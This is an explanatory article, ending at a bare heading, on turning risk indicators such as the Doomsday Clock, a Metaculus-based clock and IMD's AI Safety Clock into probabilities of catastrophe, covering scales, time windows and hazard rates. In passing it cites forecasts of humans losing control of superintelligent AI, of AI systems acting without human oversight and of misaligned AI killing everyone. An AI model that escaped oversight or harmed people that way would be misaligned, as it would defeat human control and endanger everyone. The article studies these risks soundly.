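# Converting risk scales into probabilities of catastrophe: definitions, units and validation

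## Background: risk indicators, probabilities and the Doomsday Clock

Risk indicators are clock times, colours, numbers or phrases that people use to express how large a risk is. Some describe the risk of a nuclear war, a pandemic or another disaster that could end civilisation or kill everyone. Readers often try to work out a probability from such an indicator. To do so they need a conversion, which is a stated rule for turning the indicator's value into a probability and back. Without one, any percentage they derive from a colour or a clock time is made up.

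The Doomsday Clock is the best-known indicator of this kind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a Chicago nonprofit that publishes a magazine on man-made dangers, has kept the Clock since 1947. Midnight stands for catastrophe, and the Bulletin announces how many minutes or seconds remain. The Clock was first set at seven minutes to midnight. It was farthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, and since 27 January 2026 it has stood at 85 seconds, the closest so far. The Bulletin does not give a percentage chance of catastrophe for that setting.

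### How the Bulletin sets the Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped to build the first atomic weapons founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. The Clock first appeared on the magazine's cover in 1947. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to one of those scientists, drew it and chose seven minutes to midnight because the position "suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The starting value was therefore not an estimate of risk. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, place the Clock's real beginning in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon and the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand from seven minutes to three. That change turned the Clock from a picture into an indicator that could go up and down with events.

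Rabinowitch decided every move of the Clock himself, after talking to colleagues, until he died in 1973 and a board took over. Today the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a panel of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, sets the Clock every year. It consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The Clock concerned nuclear war until 2007, when climate change and dangers from the life sciences were added.

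Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin at the time, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the board judges whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years, rather than feeding data into a computer to get a time. The board may move the Clock at any point, but chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because it had already taken the rising tension into account. Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago physicist who chairs the board, said in an interview with Liron Shapira (2026) that members split into groups by subject, write papers on what worries them, present these to one another and argue until they agree. Their basic question is whether things have got better or worse over the past year. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, an interviewee who takes part in the process admits that this makes the experts uncomfortable, because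 they have to drop all nuance and answer "better", "worse" or "the same" across fields that few of them know equally well.

### What midnight stands for

In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes midnight as "the imagery of apocalypse" and the Clock as an indicator of the world's vulnerability to "global catastrophe caused by man-made technologies". Neither phrase sets a threshold, such as a number of deaths or whether survivors could rebuild. The wording has also changed over the decades. In 1953 the Bulletin wrote of atomic explosions striking midnight "for Western civilization", which is narrower than the whole world. An encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that the Bulletin does not appear to define precisely what "destroying the world" means.

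Journalists have explained midnight in different ways. When the Clock moved in January 2026, WRTV's *Doomsday clock now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) described midnight as the point at which humans have made Earth uninhabitable. The Daily Beast's *Doomsday Clock Inches Closer to Midnight Than Ever Before* (2026) described it as a point of extreme global danger, with no actual apocalypse predicted. A photo caption in PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) mentioned only the perceived likelihood of nuclear catastrophe. An uninhabitable Earth is an event that can have a probability, but "extreme danger" is already a statement about probability, so it makes little sense to ask how probable midnight is under that definition.

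Researchers who study such disasters distinguish three kinds of event:

- Extinction is the death of all humans, with no later generations.
- A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide scale that need not kill everyone. The term has no fixed threshold, so each author has to supply one, such as the death of a tenth or of half the world's population.
- An existential catastrophe is extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, for instance a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

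By the usual thresholds, every extinction is an existential catastrophe and every existential catastrophe is a global one, though most imaginable global catastrophes would leave survivors who recover. So over the same period, extinction is at most as probable as existential catastrophe, which is at most as probable as global catastrophe, and the gaps may be very large. A percentage given without a named event could refer to any of the three.

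### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even if the event were clear, the Clock's type of scale would be the next obstacle. An ordinal scale gives only an order, just as places in a race show who finished first but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only a convention. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense on it. Probability allows such ratios too, so a 20% chance is twice a 10% chance.

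The EA Forum entry classifies the Clock as merely ordinal. The Bulletin does not claim that 23:58 carries half the risk of 23:59, as a ratio scale would require, or that the step from 23:56 to 23:57 equals the step from 23:54 to 23:55, as an interval scale would. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, so the letters A, B, C and D could replace the settings of 17 minutes, seven minutes, two minutes and 85 seconds without any loss of information. Any other labels in the same order would work equally well, including countless lists of percentages that contradict one another on everything except the order.

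The Clock moved four seconds closer to midnight in January 2026 and one second closer a year before, but nobody can say whether the larger move represents more added danger, let alone four times as much. The comparison is harder still because the Bulletin has gone from counting minutes to counting seconds in the past few years, as Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) reports. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* suggested in 2018, half in jest, that the experts were taking small steps to avoid running out of room. If so, the size of a step depends partly on how close the Clock already is to midnight.

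The Clock's ranking of years by danger is also less reliable than it looks. If the board compares each year only with the one before, its judgments can rank distant years only when they all point the same way. If it judges one year worse and the next better, those two judgments don't show whether the world is now more or less dangerous than at the start. To settle that, the board has to compare the present directly with the distant past, but the list of dangers and the people judging them have both changed since then. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1960, when it concerned nuclear war and Rabinowitch alone set it, and again in 2002, when a board set it, so the matching settings are weak evidence that the two years were equally dangerous.

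The Bulletin does compare risk across decades. In 2020 the board called the situation more dangerous than ever, "even at the height of the Cold War". Tom Chivers, a science writer, thought this absurd. In *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off*, Chivers (2020) points out that the Clock stood further from midnight after the first hydrogen bomb tests, when two hostile powers were arming against each other, than it did in 2020. Whether or not he is right about the dangers, the disagreement is about ranking, which is all an ordinal scale is supposed to provide, and the published procedure offers no way to resolve it. The procedure does support a judgement that the situation is better than, worse than or unchanged from the previous year.

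### Probabilities, time windows and hazard rates

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or between 0% and 100%. It sometimes summarises a frequency, such as the fraction of similar ships that sank. No such record exists for the end of civilisation. Holz told Shapira that humanity has had "one run at it", so the frequency approach fails and only the Bayesian one remains. A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a particular person expects the event given what that person knows. It should change by definite rules when new evidence arrives. Two well-informed people can therefore hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

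Degrees of belief can still be good or bad, and the usual test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% probability, about 10% of them happen. The test requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so it is easy to apply to rain forecasts but can't be applied to forecasts of the end of the world.

A probability also needs a time window, the period in which the event must happen to count. A rolling window has a constant length and starts from the present, such as the next 100 years. A window with a fixed end date, such as 2100, shortens every year, so a forecaster whose view of the danger never changes should still lower the percentage as the date approaches. People often leave out the window, but a 10% chance of nuclear war implies far less danger if it covers the next thousand years than if it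 covers the next week.

What connects windows of different lengths is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate h per year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. The probability that the event happens within the window is the remainder:

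P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

A hazard rate of 1% a year thus gives a 1% probability of catastrophe over one year, 9.6% over ten years and 63% over a century. The century figure is below 100% because each year's 1% applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. If the hazard rate changes from year to year, the probability of surviving the whole period is the product of the yearly survival probabilities. This calculation requires an assumption about how the rate changes, which a clock time or a colour does not provide.

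### The chairman's own estimate

Holz's interview shows that a clock time can't be converted directly into a percentage, even by the person who chairs the board. Shapira asked him for his "P(doom)", a slang term for the probability someone assigns to the worst outcome. Holz wanted definitions first. He said he could just repeat "eighty-five seconds", but that this would not help.

He first defined the event as the end of civilisation, which he said is the meaning the board generally uses with the Clock. Some people may survive, but there is no electricity, mobile phones or functioning government. In the terms above, this is a global catastrophe, and it is existential only if the loss is permanent. He then chose a time window on the order of a century, guessing that this was what Shapira meant. He also said he was counting all causes together, whereas people who talk about P(doom) usually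 mean the risk from artificial intelligence alone.

Holz then gave his estimate as a distribution because he did not trust any single number. He would be shocked if the true figure were below 20%, he did not believe it was 99%, and he put the peak at 30 or 40%, "maybe up to fifty". He called the result ridiculously high.

These figures are Holz's personal estimate. He told Shapira that his own way of thinking about the risks is distinct from what the Clock represents, and the board has not adopted his distribution. He also did not compute it from the 85-second setting. He said "there's no math involved" in setting the Clock, only expertise, informed discussion and consensus. The interview is therefore not evidence that 85 seconds means 40%.

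Once the event and time window are specified, though, the numbers can be checked against each other, which is an advantage over the clock time. A chance of 30 to 50% over a century corresponds to a constant hazard rate of roughly 0.4 to 0.7% a year. Shapira later suggested that people might muddle through with nuclear weapons at a risk of one percent a year "or whatever", and Holz called that very optimistic. But one percent a year for a century comes to 63%, which is above the peak of Holz's distribution for all causes. The transcript doesn't show whether he thinks that many nuclear wars would stop short of ending civilisation, whether he expects the danger to fall later in the century, or whether he gave two rough answers an hour apart and never compared them.

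The same conversation also shows how easily an estimate for one event can be turned into an estimate for another. Shapira asked how likely humanity was to lose control of a superintelligent AI by 2050, and Holz answered around 10 or 20%, with large uncertainty. About 15 minutes later, Shapira restated this as a 10 to 20% chance of misaligned AI killing everybody. Loss of control might lead to extinction, but Holz had said he was "more fuzzy" about what would follow it.

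Shapira urged Holz to reverse the board's order of work by first settling on a probability and then publishing a table that converts it into a clock time. Holz liked the idea. He has been working on what he calls a doomsday equation, with a term for each danger, a starting probability for each term and a justification for every choice. He has found that the interactions between dangers are the hard part. Estimating each danger separately gives reasonable-sounding numbers, but even mild links between dangers change the total radically. Drought and mass migration could start a war that turns nuclear, and an AI system in a chain of command could launch the missiles. A model that treats the dangers as independent would leave out these links, and one that adds up a separate figure for each danger might count the same war twice.

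### Objections to the Clock, and the defence

Critics complain that the Doomsday Clock has no method, that it always stands close to midnight, and that nobody can interpret its moves. James Ball made all three points in the New Statesman when the Clock stood at 90 seconds to midnight. He asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had reviewed it. He compared the Clock to a scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99, because the hand has never been more than 17 minutes from midnight. He also found it hard to know what a backward move means, since real clocks run in one direction. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* had already raised the problem of the narrow range in 2015. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy veteran friendlier to the Bulletin, worried in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) that a clock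 so near midnight loses its power, and wondered what a move of a few seconds means.

The Doomsday Clock is an ordinal scale, so the distance to midnight does not measure a quantity. This weakens the complaint about its narrow range, which assumes that 17 minutes out of a whole day must mean near-certain doom. The range is narrow in large part because the original drawing showed only part of the dial. In 1991 the directors had to put the hand outside that part to reach 17 minutes. Still, Ball has a point that readers will take the minutes literally, and the Bulletin bears some responsibility for this because it chose the image of a clock.

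People at the Bulletin answer that the Clock was never a measuring instrument, and Holz says it is not predictive. Lawrence Krauss, who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, conceded in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* that the founders could have picked a very different symbol. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current head, told 404 Media that the Clock is a warning and "a call to action", and doubted that a plain statement by scientists would reach as many people. Cirincione agrees with her, saying that others have tried to find a better symbol and none has come close.

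Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks then at Oxford, gave the most careful version of this defence in an essay for The Conversation (2015), which also offers a rough yearly probability of nuclear war. A journalist had asked the Bulletin's panel why anyone should believe the warning after 68 years without an apocalypse, and the panel replied that it was "not in the business of forecasting". Sandberg accepted this answer and argued that the Clock measures the "strong feeling of urgency" of the people who set it, rather than time, probability or distance. He compared such expert judgement to the children's game in which players hear "warmer" or "colder" and can tell which way to move but not how far they have to go. He acknowledged that experts can feel too much or too little urgency.

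This reading answers the question about seconds, because nobody expects a feeling to come in exact units. But if the Clock shows how alarmed a group of experts is, it gives a doubter no independent reason to share the alarm. The reasons have to come from the statement that accompanies the setting. The Bulletin has also gone beyond this reading by making claims about probability. In 2015, the year of the panel's reply, the board wrote that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high", and in 2026 it wrote that delay had increased the probability of catastrophe. Neither claim included a number, a time window or a threshold.

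### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at "somewhere between one out of three, and even". He did not know how close a Soviet submarine, B-59, had come to firing a nuclear torpedo. Chivers recounts that American ships were trying to force B-59 to the surface with warning charges. The captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and his political officer consented, which would have been enough on the other submarines of the flotilla. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board too, and he talked them out of it.

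The Doomsday Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight, its setting since 1960, throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which was over within days. Its next move was back to twelve minutes in 1963, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Spectator's *What's moved the Doomsday Clock the most?* (2023) remarks that, by the Clock, the crisis was a time of optimism compared with 2023.

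The Bulletin can reply with Rabinowitch's explanation that he meant the Clock to follow basic changes in a continuous danger, not the ups and downs of the struggle between the powers. By that standard the move to twelve minutes is defensible, because the fright of 1962 helped persuade both governments to cooperate and may well have made the following years safer. The Clock had no yearly schedule in 1962, and Rabinowitch moved the hand when he saw reason to. A yearly schedule would hardly have helped, since the crisis fell between one January and the next.

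The omission matters a great deal when estimating a probability. If the crisis itself carried a one-in-three chance of war, the low end of Kennedy's range, and the rest of 1962 carried a 1% chance, a figure chosen for illustration, then the chance of avoiding war all year was two thirds times 0.99, or 66%. That leaves a 34% chance of war, nearly all of it from a few days in October. An indicator that follows only the background level would have shown 1%. A probability for a given period has to include every spike in that period, even those nobody can yet date.

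More frequent settings of the Clock would have reflected some of this, but not all. According to Beard and Bronson, the story of the submarine B-59 remained largely unknown until 2002. Chivers, despite his scorn, accepts that the Bulletin could not have moved the hand in response to an argument on board that it had no way of hearing about.

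## What a conversion must define

Scharf (2017), in *Putting Odds on the Human Future*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network, described the Doomsday Clock as an estimate of how likely a global catastrophe is. He wanted something more quantitative, a set of running odds on what will happen to humanity. Anyone who wants such odds, from a new indicator or an old one, has to settle seven things first:

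- the event, with a threshold that lets an observer tell whether it has happened
- the time window, with its start and its end
- the conditions, such as whether governments go on trying to prevent the event and whether another catastrophe may come first
- the person or group whose probability it is and, for a group, the method of combining its members' answers
- the function that turns each value of the indicator into a probability, and the inverse function that turns a probability back into a value
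- the uncertainty around the result
- the rule for updating, meaning what makes the indicator move, and how far

A plain sentence can define several of these without a risk scale. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This estimate specifies the event, the time window and the speaker, and it needs no conversion function because it is already a probability. It doesn't specify what Hubinger assumes about prevention, and "more than 10%" could mean anything from just over 10% to near-certainty.

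### The Metaculus Doomsday Clock

Metaculus is a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events and the site combines them into one forecast. An EA Forum user built the Metaculus Doomsday Clock on top of it, as an alternative to the Bulletin's clock. It has a stated function:

time to midnight = 24 hours × (1 − p)

Here p is the median forecast that humanity will be extinct by 2100. A 0% chance puts the hand 24 hours before midnight, and each percentage point moves it 14 minutes and 24 seconds closer, so a 100% chance puts it at midnight. The forecast comes from jzima's (2017) question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which about 1,800 of the site's users had answered by October 2025. The median then stood at 1%, which puts the hand 23 hours, 45 minutes and 36 seconds before midnight.

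The inverse is p = 1 − t / 24 hours, where t is the time to midnight. It converts the Bulletin's setting of 85 seconds to 99.9% and its 1991 setting of 17 minutes to 98.8%. The Bulletin's clock can't be on this scale, though a reader who takes the dial literally will arrive at numbers like these, especially after reading in Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?* (2026) that midnight represents "total annihilation". On this scale, everything that has happened since 1947, including the end of the Cold War, would have moved the chance of extinction by little more than one percentage point. Holz, whose own estimate for the end of civilisation peaks at 30 or 40%, would have to set the hand more than 14 hours before midnight.

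The function that converts probabilities into clock positions determines which changes people will notice. The Metaculus clock is evenly spaced, so a large proportional increase in a small risk can look small. If the chance of extinction rose from 0.1% to 1%, the danger would be ten times as great, but the hand would move by 13 minutes out of 24 hours, slightly less than it would for a rise from 50% to 51%.

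### One known point does not fix a function

Suppose, for illustration, that the Bulletin's board announced that 85 seconds means 40% and midnight means 100%. The 40% is borrowed from Holz's personal estimate. We still couldn't convert the rest of the Clock's history, because many functions pass through those two points.

In one of them, the probability shrinks by the same factor with every further second from midnight:

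p = exp(−t / a)

Putting in 85 seconds and 40% gives a = 85 / ln 2.5, or 92.8 seconds. Another function works on the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If twice the distance from midnight means half the odds, then

p = 1 / (1 + t / b)

and the same point gives b = 85 / 1.5, or 56.7 seconds. Here is what the two functions make of five settings of the Clock:

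| Setting | p = exp(−t / 92.8 s) | p = 1 / (1 + t / 56.7 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 seconds (2026) | 40% | 40% |
| 89 seconds (2025) | 38% | 39% |
| 2.5 minutes (2017) | 20% | 27% |
| 7 minutes (1947) | 1.1% | 12% |
| 17 minutes (1991) | 0.002% | 5% |

For the last two years the functions agree to within about a percentage point, so recent moves of the hand would not help anyone choose between them. For 1991 they differ by a factor of about 3,000, with one putting that year's danger at 1 in 60,000 and the other at 1 in 19. A straight line through the same two points is even worse, because it reaches zero at 142 seconds and so implies that there was no danger in 2017.

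Many curves besides these two fit the known points. Any probability between 0 and 40% is possible for the 17-minute setting, because joining that point to the two known points with straight lines gives a falling curve. The two announced values therefore establish only that the probability for 1991 was below 40%, which already follows from the order of the settings.

Knowing the probability for more settings would narrow the gaps. If 17 minutes meant 1%, for example, then 7 minutes would have to mean between 1% and 40%. A complete table with a probability for every setting, which Shapira urged on Holz, would work as well as a formula. Either would also require the scale to have stayed the same since 1947, which is doubtful because the clock's subject and the people who set it have changed.

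### Fixed end dates and rolling windows

The Metaculus clock has a fixed end date, 2100. A commenter on the proposal suggested "the next century" instead, because with a fixed date the hand would move away from midnight as 2100 approached.

At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction in the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is 1 − 0.999^74, or 7.1%, and the clock shows 22 hours and 17 minutes to midnight. In 2076, with 24 years left, the chance is 2.4% and the clock shows 23 hours and 26 minutes. The hand has moved back by more than an hour, although the annual risk has not changed. A rolling 100-year window removes this drift, because the chance is 9.5% in both years and the clock stays at 21 hours and 43 minutes.

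A fixed end date can also hide a growing danger. If the forecast risk by 2100 is 1% in both 2026 and 2076, the hand will be in the same position in both years. But the remaining period will have shrunk from 74 years to 24, so the hazard rate will have roughly tripled, from about 0.014% to about 0.042% a year.

Rolling windows are more work, because somebody has to put a new question to the forecasters every year, with a new closing date. A cheaper repair is to keep the fixed date and publish the average hazard rate that the forecast implies:

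h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

where P is the forecast and T the number of years left. This gives 0.1% in both 2026 and 2076 in the example above. It says nothing about whether the danger is spread evenly over the years or bunched in a few of them. The organiser of *Forecasting thread existential risk*, a discussion on the EA Forum, went further and asked each participant for the probability of an existential catastrophe at any given time. Such a curve lets a reader work out the figure for any window, and the organiser's aim was indeed to make people's forecasts comparable.

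People mix up the two kinds of window in ordinary speech. Tang reports that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger's figure was for the next decade. Coxon's phrase sets a fixed end date three or four years away, while Hubinger's window runs to 2036. If Hubinger's number were exactly 10% and the hazard rate constant, his chance for Coxon's window would be 3 or 4%. He may well expect more of the danger in the later years, which would make that chance lower.

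A window can also start at an event instead of a date. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* covers the first five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning a machine about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. The median forecast in late 2024 was 1%. To convert this into a probability of extinction by 2100, a reader would also need to estimate whether and when AGI will arrive, and the risk after the first five years.

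### How the choice of event moves the number

Even extinction needs a definition. A trader in *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, pointed out that moving everybody's mind into a computer would count as extinction, because the rules specify biological humans. A deadline can also exclude a slow extinction. If all births stopped in 2030, extinction would be certain, but people in their seventies would still be alive in 2100, so the Metaculus forecast would resolve as "no".

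Metaculus users also forecast disasters short of extinction, in a set of questions called the Ragnarök series. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the developer of the series, defines a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years. A near extinction starts with such a fall and reaches at least 95% within 25 years. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asks about the milder event. The forecast was 35% in August 2025 and 33% in October, when the forecast for extinction was 1%. The developer's table of September 2023 gives a figure for near extinction from each cause, and these add up to 3.66%.

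The clock's function turns the three forecasts into very different times:

| Event by 2100 | Forecast | Time to midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 23 h 46 min |
| Population falls by 95% (sum over causes, 2023) | 3.66% | 23 h 7 min |
| Population falls by 10% within five years | 33% | 16 h 5 min |

No fixed multiplier converts the probability of one event into the probability of another. A 2022 forecasting tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and extinction at 6%, a ratio of about three to one. Superforecasters, who have strong records on short-range questions, gave median estimates of 9% and 1%, a ratio of nine to one.

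The ratio also depends on the cause. In the 2023 table, nuclear war had a 2.86% chance of causing a catastrophe and AI had 6.16%, roughly twice as much. For near extinction the figures were 0.06% and 3.39%, making AI more than fifty times as likely a cause. On these forecasts, an indicator for 10% falls should give nuclear weapons substantial weight, while one for near extinction could give them almost none. A board needs to choose between the two events before it can decide how much a new arms treaty should move the hand.

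Forecasts of different outcomes can be compatible even when they seem to contradict each other. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the EA Forum, compared the Metaculus forecast for extinction, then 0.3%, with the Ragnarök series. From the series, the post derived two probabilities of a population fall of more than 95%: 12.16% from the ordinary community forecast and 3.66% from a version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. Its author thought the forecasts seemed contradictory, but 0.3% and 3.66% are compatible if about one such collapse in twelve ends in extinction.

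The 12.16% is harder to accept. A commenter who redid the calculation got 3.5%. Combining the 2023 table's chances of a 10% fall as if the causes were independent gives exactly 12.16%, so the figure may be for a 10% fall instead. A separate Metaculus question, *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling*, allows a rough check. In October 2025 its forecast was 22% for a fall below 400 million, about 5% of today's population. If extinction has a 1% chance and follows 22% of such collapses, the chance of such a collapse is about 4.5%, much closer to 3.66% than to 12.16%. This check is weak because the forecast was 30% in late 2024 and the question had only 36 forecasters, with a range from 6.5% to 60%.

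Wording can even make estimates inconsistent with each other. The same EA Forum post describes a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a probability that future AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They also gave a probability that this would happen through humans losing control of AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but the survey's figure for it was higher.

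#### The dispute over the X-Risk Tree

A web developer in the effective altruism movement designed another replacement for the Doomsday Clock, a diagram of branching futures that he called the X-Risk Tree. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its potential. The tree took its probabilities from the Ragnarök series, and a commenter objected that the name didn't fit them. They were probabilities of 10% and 95% falls in population before 2100, not of extinction or existential catastrophe. The chance of a 95% fall sets an upper limit on the chance of extinction, but not on existential risk, because humanity could lose its potential while most people stayed alive, for example under a worldwide tyranny that never ended.

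The commenter was right about existential risk. The upper limit on extinction needs a small correction because the Ragnarök questions count only collapses that begin with a 10% fall in population within five years, so they would miss a slow decline to zero. The commenter's proposed title, "How likely is a global catastrophe in our lifetimes?", names the right event but replaces a clear end date with a vague one. The developer agreed that his original title was "a little fudged", offered $100 for a better one, and picked "Possible Worlds Tree". The new title removes the false claim, but visitors now have to look elsewhere to learn what the numbers mean.

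### Conditions: prevention and rival catastrophes

A forecast may include everything that people will do to avoid the disaster, or it may assume that they do nothing more. IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, a web page of the Swiss business school IMD, lists among other experts' predictions one by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He gave a 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years "without strict regulation". Dropping the last three words changes the claim. To get an unconditional probability, a reader has to weigh the two cases:

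P = P(regulation) × P(extinction if regulated) + P(no regulation) × P(extinction if not)

Suppose, for illustration, that strict regulation had an even chance of passing and would cut the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. The overall probability would then be 6%. (The even chance and the 2% are invented.) Both 6% and 10% are valid figures, but they suit different purposes. Someone planning a pension needs the 6%. A legislator deciding whether to regulate needs the 10% and the 2%, and would be misled by the 6% because it already includes a guess about how the legislature will vote. Warnings like the Bulletin's are meant to change what governments do, so the definition of such an indicator should specify whether its value allows for the warning's effect.

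*We made a map of the doom debate* presents an online tree of AI futures that shows both kinds of probability at each branch. The first is the chance that a certain kind of world comes about and ends in catastrophe. The second, printed below it, is the chance of the same outcome assuming the earlier branches have already come true. The second can be far larger than the first, and a reader could not tell them apart in a screenshot that cropped out the labels.

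When an indicator covers only one cause of catastrophe, the conversion must also define how to treat the other causes. Suppose nuclear war would end civilisation at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and all other causes together at 0.4%. Over a century, the probability of nuclear war ending civilisation is 9.5% if we ignore the other causes. But another cause could end civilisation first, so the probability that nuclear war is what ends it is 7.9%, a fifth of the total probability of 39%. Adding up probabilities that each ignore the other causes overstates the total, and the error grows with the size of the risks.

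Global catastrophes can happen more than once, so the probabilities of individual causes can add up to more than the chance of at least one catastrophe. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a reader noticed that the Ragnarök figures for individual causes added up to about 14%, and that the forecast for a catastrophe of any kind also seemed to be 14%. The reader asked whether this left no room for unknown dangers. Another replied that the questions seem to cover any catastrophe by 2100, not just the first. On that reading, a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered plague in 2060 would both count, so the matching totals do not show that unknown dangers are negligible.

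### Whose probability, and how sure

The Metaculus clock uses the median, the middle forecast when all are ranked by size. The choice matters greatly for risks like these because a few forecasters give very high numbers. In early 2025, the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1% among 44 forecasters. The clock's function converts the median to 23 hours and 46 minutes and the mean to 19 hours and 25 minutes. Both are valid summaries. The median shows what a typical forecaster believes and ignores how extreme the outliers are, which is useful if the outlying forecasters are careless but loses information if they know something the others don't.

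Metaculus has published a second aggregate, which adjusts for calibration and gives more weight to forecasters with good track records. The details of that adjustment do not seem to be public, according to a comment under the 2023 table, and without them an outsider can't reproduce the aggregate.

A group that sets a clock must also decide whether to average its members' estimates before or after converting them to clock times. Suppose two board members use the exponential function from the earlier illustration. One puts the probability at 1%, which corresponds to 427 seconds, and the other at 40%, which corresponds to 85 seconds. If they average their probabilities, they get 20.5%, and the clock shows 147 seconds. If they average their clock times, they get 256 seconds, which converts back to 6.3%, less than a third of 20.5%. The order makes no difference on the Metaculus clock because its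 function is a straight line.

A single clock hand cannot show uncertainty. Alongside the 1% for extinction, Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* gave a range of 0.1% to 8% in early 2025, reflecting how widely the forecasters differ. On the clock, this range runs from 22 hours and 5 minutes (8%) to less than a minute and a half before 24 hours (0.1%). A shaded wedge on the dial could show it, but would need a label, because disagreement among forecasters is not the same as each forecaster's doubt about their own estimate, and forecasters can agree closely on a number they all consider shaky.

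### Rules for updating, and the newer clocks

The hand of the Metaculus clock simply follows the forecast, but forecasts move for reasons other than changes in the danger. One of the Ragnarök questions is whether an AI catastrophe, if it occurs, will cut the population by 95% or more. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* recorded a forecast of 68% in October 2024, with 226 forecasters. The forecast had dropped to 22% by August 2025. A month later, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) showed that it had risen to 30%, with 309 forecasters.

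In October 2024 the site also gave a 30% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 37% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred. Multiplying the three figures gives a 7.5% chance of near extinction through AI. Replacing only the 68% with 22% lowers the result to 2.4%, which would move a clock of the Metaculus type back by more than an hour. New forecasters with different opinions are a more likely explanation for the change than AI catastrophes becoming three times less deadly in ten months. An updating rule should specify how to treat new forecasters, for instance by reporting separately how returning forecasters changed their answers.

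IMD's AI Safety Clock, launched in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight, has no stated conversion. IMD moved it forward four minutes in September 2025, its biggest step until then (IMD, 2025), and another two in March 2026, to 18 minutes. The clock concerns "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning AI systems that act without human oversight and could do significant harm. On the project's main page, IMD describes midnight as a critical point at which such systems could inflict significant harm. In its announcement of the March move, IMD (2026) calls midnight a tipping point at which they could be dangerous for humanity.

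Both descriptions contain the word "could", so midnight is the moment when a disaster becomes possible, even if none follows. The descriptions give no threshold for "significant harm" and no time window. IMD says it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AI, and it dismisses most experts' predictions as speculative opinion. That position is consistent, but it means the 18 minutes can't substitute for those predictions. Putting them through the Metaculus function would give 98.75%, which does not reflect IMD's views.

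The rule for updating the clock is also loose. IMD follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, adds expert judgement, and considers how sophisticated AI systems are, how independently they act and how much they can do in the physical world. It publishes no weights for these. In March 2026 it named some developments that would probably matter for the next move, including AI agents that run continuously across organisations with little human oversight. Outsiders can therefore check later whether IMD reacted to these developments, but they can't check whether it reacted by the right amount, because nobody has said how many minutes such agents should move the clock.

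A smaller project, Inhumain's *AI Doomsday Clock*, scores eight risk factors every month and publishes the reasoning, so readers can see which factor moved the hand and dispute its score. The total of the eight scores is still an index, though, and needs its own function to convert it into a probability. If the total doubles, the chance of catastrophe may have doubled, risen tenfold or hardly changed.

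## Fixed-time and fixed-probability units

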